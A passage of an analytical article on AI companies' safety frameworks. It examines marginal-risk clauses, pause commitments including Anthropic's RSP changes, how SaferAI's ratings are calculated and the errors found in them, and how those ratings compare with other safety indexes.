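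Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model may prevent little harm if criminals can already use an equally capable model without safeguards. This argument is reasonable but limited. OpenAI adds that it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

But a company would have to know that the other model is as capable and less protected. Anthropic couldn't even determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had definitely passed a threshold, as Williams and colleagues point out, and competitors may keep some of their safeguards secret. Even if the company knew this, a second unprotected model can add risk if more people use it, or if attackers can combine the two.

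One company's weaker safeguards could also allow several others to weaken theirs at once. Standards could fall gradually too. If ten companies in turn each added half a percentage point of yearly risk and called it small, a 1% risk would become about 6% without any company breaking its own policy. European transport regulators use marginal risk in a much safer way, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, whereas the AI companies' clauses can make the least careful competitor the standard.

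### Promises to pause

The last step is to stop if the safeguards aren't good enough. The four companies with the highest scores all made commitments with gaps or conditions. OpenAI promises to halt development at its "critical" capability level but doesn't address withdrawing models it has already released. Meta promises to stop if its safeguards fail, subject to its "uniquely enable" test. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, with withdrawal of released models as a last resort.

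Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that bear directly on KRIs. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. RAND calls its highest security level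 "currently not possible". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he admits that it was easy to mistake it for a binding promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise it wouldn't have kept.

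Later versions have not restored the general promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it did not commit to doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains two narrower commitments to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

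Both conditions require Anthropic to know about its competitors, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. The same requirement makes marginal-risk clauses so hard to apply. Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

Version 3.4 improves on one earlier step by requiring Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months that analyses the risk remaining after its safeguards, for each threat it covers. If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its contribution look small. But Anthropic doesn't have to quantify the remaining risk, and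 it still hasn't set a numerical limit to compare it with.

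## How the scores are calculated and what they show

The first edition of SaferAI's ratings, in October 2024, scored companies from 0 to 5. Since 2025 SaferAI has used percentages, and each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A 0% means that the company's framework doesn't mention the criterion, and 50% means that the framework covers it with important gaps. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought they needed more precision to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. Saying that a company "may" do something earns a lower mark than saying that it will.

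SaferAI weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance. For the twelve-company study, one researcher scored three of the dimensions, including risk analysis and evaluation, and another scored risk governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency between companies. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, usually with a quotation and a suggested improvement. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an "aspirational benchmark", so they do not expect a company to score 100% today.

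### Meta's score, step by step

Meta's marks in the twelve-company study show how the weights work. It received 75%, 10% and 0% for the three forms of risk tolerance, and nothing for the process of setting one:

tolerance = 0.8 × (75% + 10% + 0%) / 3 + 0.2 × 0% ≈ 22.7%.

For its KRIs, Meta received 50% for thresholds in words, 0% for thresholds in numbers and 25% for external KRIs:

KRIs = 0.45 × 50% + 0.45 × 0% + 0.1 × 25% = 25%.

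Its KCIs average 37.5% for containment, 5% for deployment and 0% for assurance:

KCIs = 0.35 × 37.5% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 14.9%.

Adding 25% for the proof that its threshold pairs keep risk below the tolerance, and 50% for its pause policy, gives

operation = 0.3 × 25% + 0.3 × 14.9% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 27%,

dimension = 0.35 × 22.7% + 0.65 × 27% ≈ 25%.

The study reports 27% in its main results and 30% in its appendix. Two discrepancies account for the difference. The appendix gives Meta a KRI subtotal of 33%, although the stated weights produce 25%, which adds almost two points. It also gives Meta 75% for its pause policy, where the main text gives 50%, which adds another three.

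Two other companies have the same kind of mismatch. OpenAI's pause policy gets 50% in the main text and 25% in the appendix, so the company's dimension score is 28% in the main text and 25% in the appendix. Google DeepMind's proof also gets 50% in the main text and 25% in the appendix, which changes its dimension score from 21% to 18%. As a result, OpenAI has the highest dimension score in the main text, but Meta has the highest in the appendix.

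### Scores for the dimension

The recalculated column below, which is not SaferAI's, applies the stated weights to the individual July 2025 scores published by the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | July 2025, published | July 2025, recalculated | Twelve-company study, main text | Twelve-company study, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36% | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 34% | 28% | 25% |
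| Google DeepMind | 31% | 30% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 31% | 36% | 21% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 28% | 21% | 21% |

The other seven companies in the later study range from G42 at 18% to Cohere at 5%. The median for all twelve is 17%.

The July error also affects the KRI subtotals. All five printed subtotals match the stated weights only if every company gets OpenAI's marks for numerical thresholds and external KRIs. A spreadsheet formula that kept pointing to OpenAI's column would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible. xAI lost the most, because it had 75% for numerical thresholds and OpenAI had 25%. Its subtotal should have been 56% instead of 33%, which would have put it first on the dimension instead of tied for third.

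In the twelve-company study, errors in the KRI subtotals change a company's dimension score by at most about two points. That is a large change for Cohere and Naver, which score 5% and 7%, but it doesn't affect which two companies score highest.

Small differences between companies mean little. Raising the mark for a pause policy by one step, from 25% to 50%, adds more than three points to the dimension score, and only one point separates OpenAI from Meta in the main text.

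### Why the editions are hard to compare

The overall scores look steadier than the scores for this dimension:

| Company | October 2024 (0 to 5) | July 2025 | Twelve-company study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, "moderate" | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | | | 24% |
| Meta | "very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0, "very weak" | 18% | 16% |

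Chow reported the 2024 results, which also put Mistral AI in the "very weak" group. Anthropic has led every edition overall, even though it came last of the five on risk analysis and evaluation in July 2025. It does much better on risk treatment and risk governance.

Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) to 35% in a later edition, but the scoring also changed, so the drop doesn't show that its risk management got worse. Later editions have a fourth dimension and count only companies' safety frameworks, not their other public documents.

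Stelling and colleagues defend the narrower scope by arguing that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described a method of searching for unknown risks in 2022, but the method isn't in its framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the company still uses it. Reading everything also favours companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons, but the narrower scope makes the 2024 scores a poor baseline.

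The July 2025 scores should be easier to compare with those in the twelve-company study, because Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed over time. Yet all five companies' scores on this dimension fell, by between five and ten points in the published figures. xAI and Google DeepMind lost some marks because their frameworks changed, but the study identifies no framework changes that would explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fell by six, five and nine points.

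The criteria changed from covering "most" risks to "all" risks, for both thresholds and tolerances, which probably explains part of this. The scorers may also have read the same passages more strictly. For instance, OpenAI's mark for assurance KCIs fell from 90% to 50%. Separating these effects from real changes in what companies promise would require rescoring the July frameworks under the new criteria.

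### The peer ceiling

A company at the peer ceiling would match the best mark any company received on every criterion. On this dimension the best marks add up to 23.7% for setting a tolerance and 47.9% for putting it into operation, so

peer ceiling = 0.35 × 23.7% + 0.65 × 47.9% ≈ 39%.

Stelling and colleagues give 39% in their summary and discussion, but their main results table still has 28% and their appendix has 30%. Those two figures are the highest company totals in each place, OpenAI's in the table and Meta's in the appendix. Someone apparently used the best company's score instead of combining the best marks. The mistake carries over to the overall ceiling, which is 54% in the abstract and 51% in the conclusion.

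The size of the ceiling matters for one of the study's main interpretations. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score badly on risk governance because they don't adopt existing practices, but badly on risk analysis and evaluation because mature methods may not exist yet. A ceiling of 28% would strongly support this, since OpenAI couldn't raise its score by copying its rivals. With a ceiling of 39%, OpenAI could gain eleven points by copying them, and the median company could more than double its score.

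Risk analysis and evaluation still has the lowest ceiling of the four dimensions, below risk identification (47%), risk treatment (54%) and risk governance (75%). A weaker version of the suggestion therefore holds.

A low ceiling also doesn't show whether companies are unable to do better or haven't tried. No company needs a scientific advance to consult the public about its risk tolerance, describe the outcomes it wants to prevent in every risk domain, or promise to pause without an escape clause. Full marks for those three things would raise the ceiling to about 51%. Inability better explains the other missing marks, because linking test scores to real-world risk and proving that a dangerous model won't cause harm are unsolved problems.

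### What missing numbers cost

Five criteria explicitly require numbers, and together they make up about 34% of the dimension's weight. The two numerical forms of risk tolerance carry 18.7%, numerical KRI thresholds 8.8%, and numerical KCI thresholds for containment and deployment 6.8%. A framework that fully met every other criterion but contained none of these numbers could therefore score about 66%.

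That score is slightly generous because it assumes a company could prove without numbers that its threshold pairs keep risk below its tolerance. With no credit for this proof, the company would score about 53%, still almost twice OpenAI's result.

OpenAI's marks show the same thing. Most of its shortfall, about 41 points, comes from problems such as vague thresholds and an incomplete pause policy. It loses about 31 more points on the five numerical criteria. A company that considers numerical risk estimates false precision could reasonably dispute those 31 points.

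### Promises, practice and judgement

SaferAI rates what companies write, which may differ from what they do. xAI is the clearest example. In July 2025, its draft framework earned it the highest mark of the five companies for numerical KRI thresholds. That same month it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI also released the model without a model card (a public summary of its testing), although its framework had led people to expect one.

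A score can also understate the quality of a company's risk management, if the company has good internal practices but describes them poorly. SaferAI responds that it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That seems fair as a judgement on the document, but it gives outsiders little help in predicting which company will behave better. Stelling and colleagues accept that only independent audits could settle this.

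SaferAI also concedes that it checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could set a key risk indicator threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release and still score well.

Risk tolerance is especially vulnerable to this. A company that announced it would accept a 50% yearly chance of a million deaths from each type of risk could earn all the marks for defining a tolerance, which are worth 28% of the dimension. It could also prove more easily that its residual risk stays below the limit. Only the criterion about departing from other industries' norms, worth 3.5%, would count against it. A company with a much safer but unstated limit would score far worse. The score would not reflect this problem, although the announcement would cause an outcry, which is one of SaferAI's reasons for wanting limits in writing.

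Scoring also takes judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so they publish their reasons and have several people review each score. But the reviewers all co-wrote the study, and they missed the conflicting marks for OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It still helps that SaferAI publishes its marks and weights, because outsiders could not find such errors without them.

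SaferAI worked on G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the study discloses. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. On risk analysis and evaluation it scored 18%, only one percentage point above the median, so SaferAI's help didn't produce a high score here. But G42 got the best mark of any company for describing its containment thresholds, and the study doesn't mention anyone outside SaferAI scoring G42's framework.

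Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these five could learn from the others. They also suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to publish when a company is less likely to have to keep them, which may be a more general reason for smaller companies' good marks.

### Other ratings

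The Future of Life Institute published an edition of its own index on the same day that SaferAI published its July 2025 ratings. The institute ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. SaferAI agreed on the first two but put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. In 2024, Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

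The difference is larger in later editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Google DeepMind 2.08 points (C) and Meta 1.10 (D). In the twelve-company study, Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute this to the ratings' different scopes. Other raters also consider safety research and published test results, and Google DeepMind has more of both. SaferAI considers only the company's framework. Meta's makes more explicit commitments to modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The broader indexes are therefore better for judging which company does more safety work, and SaferAI's rating is better for checking what a company has committed itself to. The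 ratings aren't fully independent of each other, since the Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's July 2025 scores in a score sheet.

The institute's July 2026 edition again ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. This is consistent with the changes that Stelling and colleagues documented in xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and it covers a period that SaferAI's twelve-company scores don't.

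Google DeepMind said that SaferAI's July 2025 ratings didn't take all of the company's safety efforts into account, Semafor reported. This is true, because SaferAI had deliberately stopped counting anything outside the frameworks. But the objection would justify a higher score for risk tolerance only if another Google DeepMind document stated how much risk the company is willing to accept.
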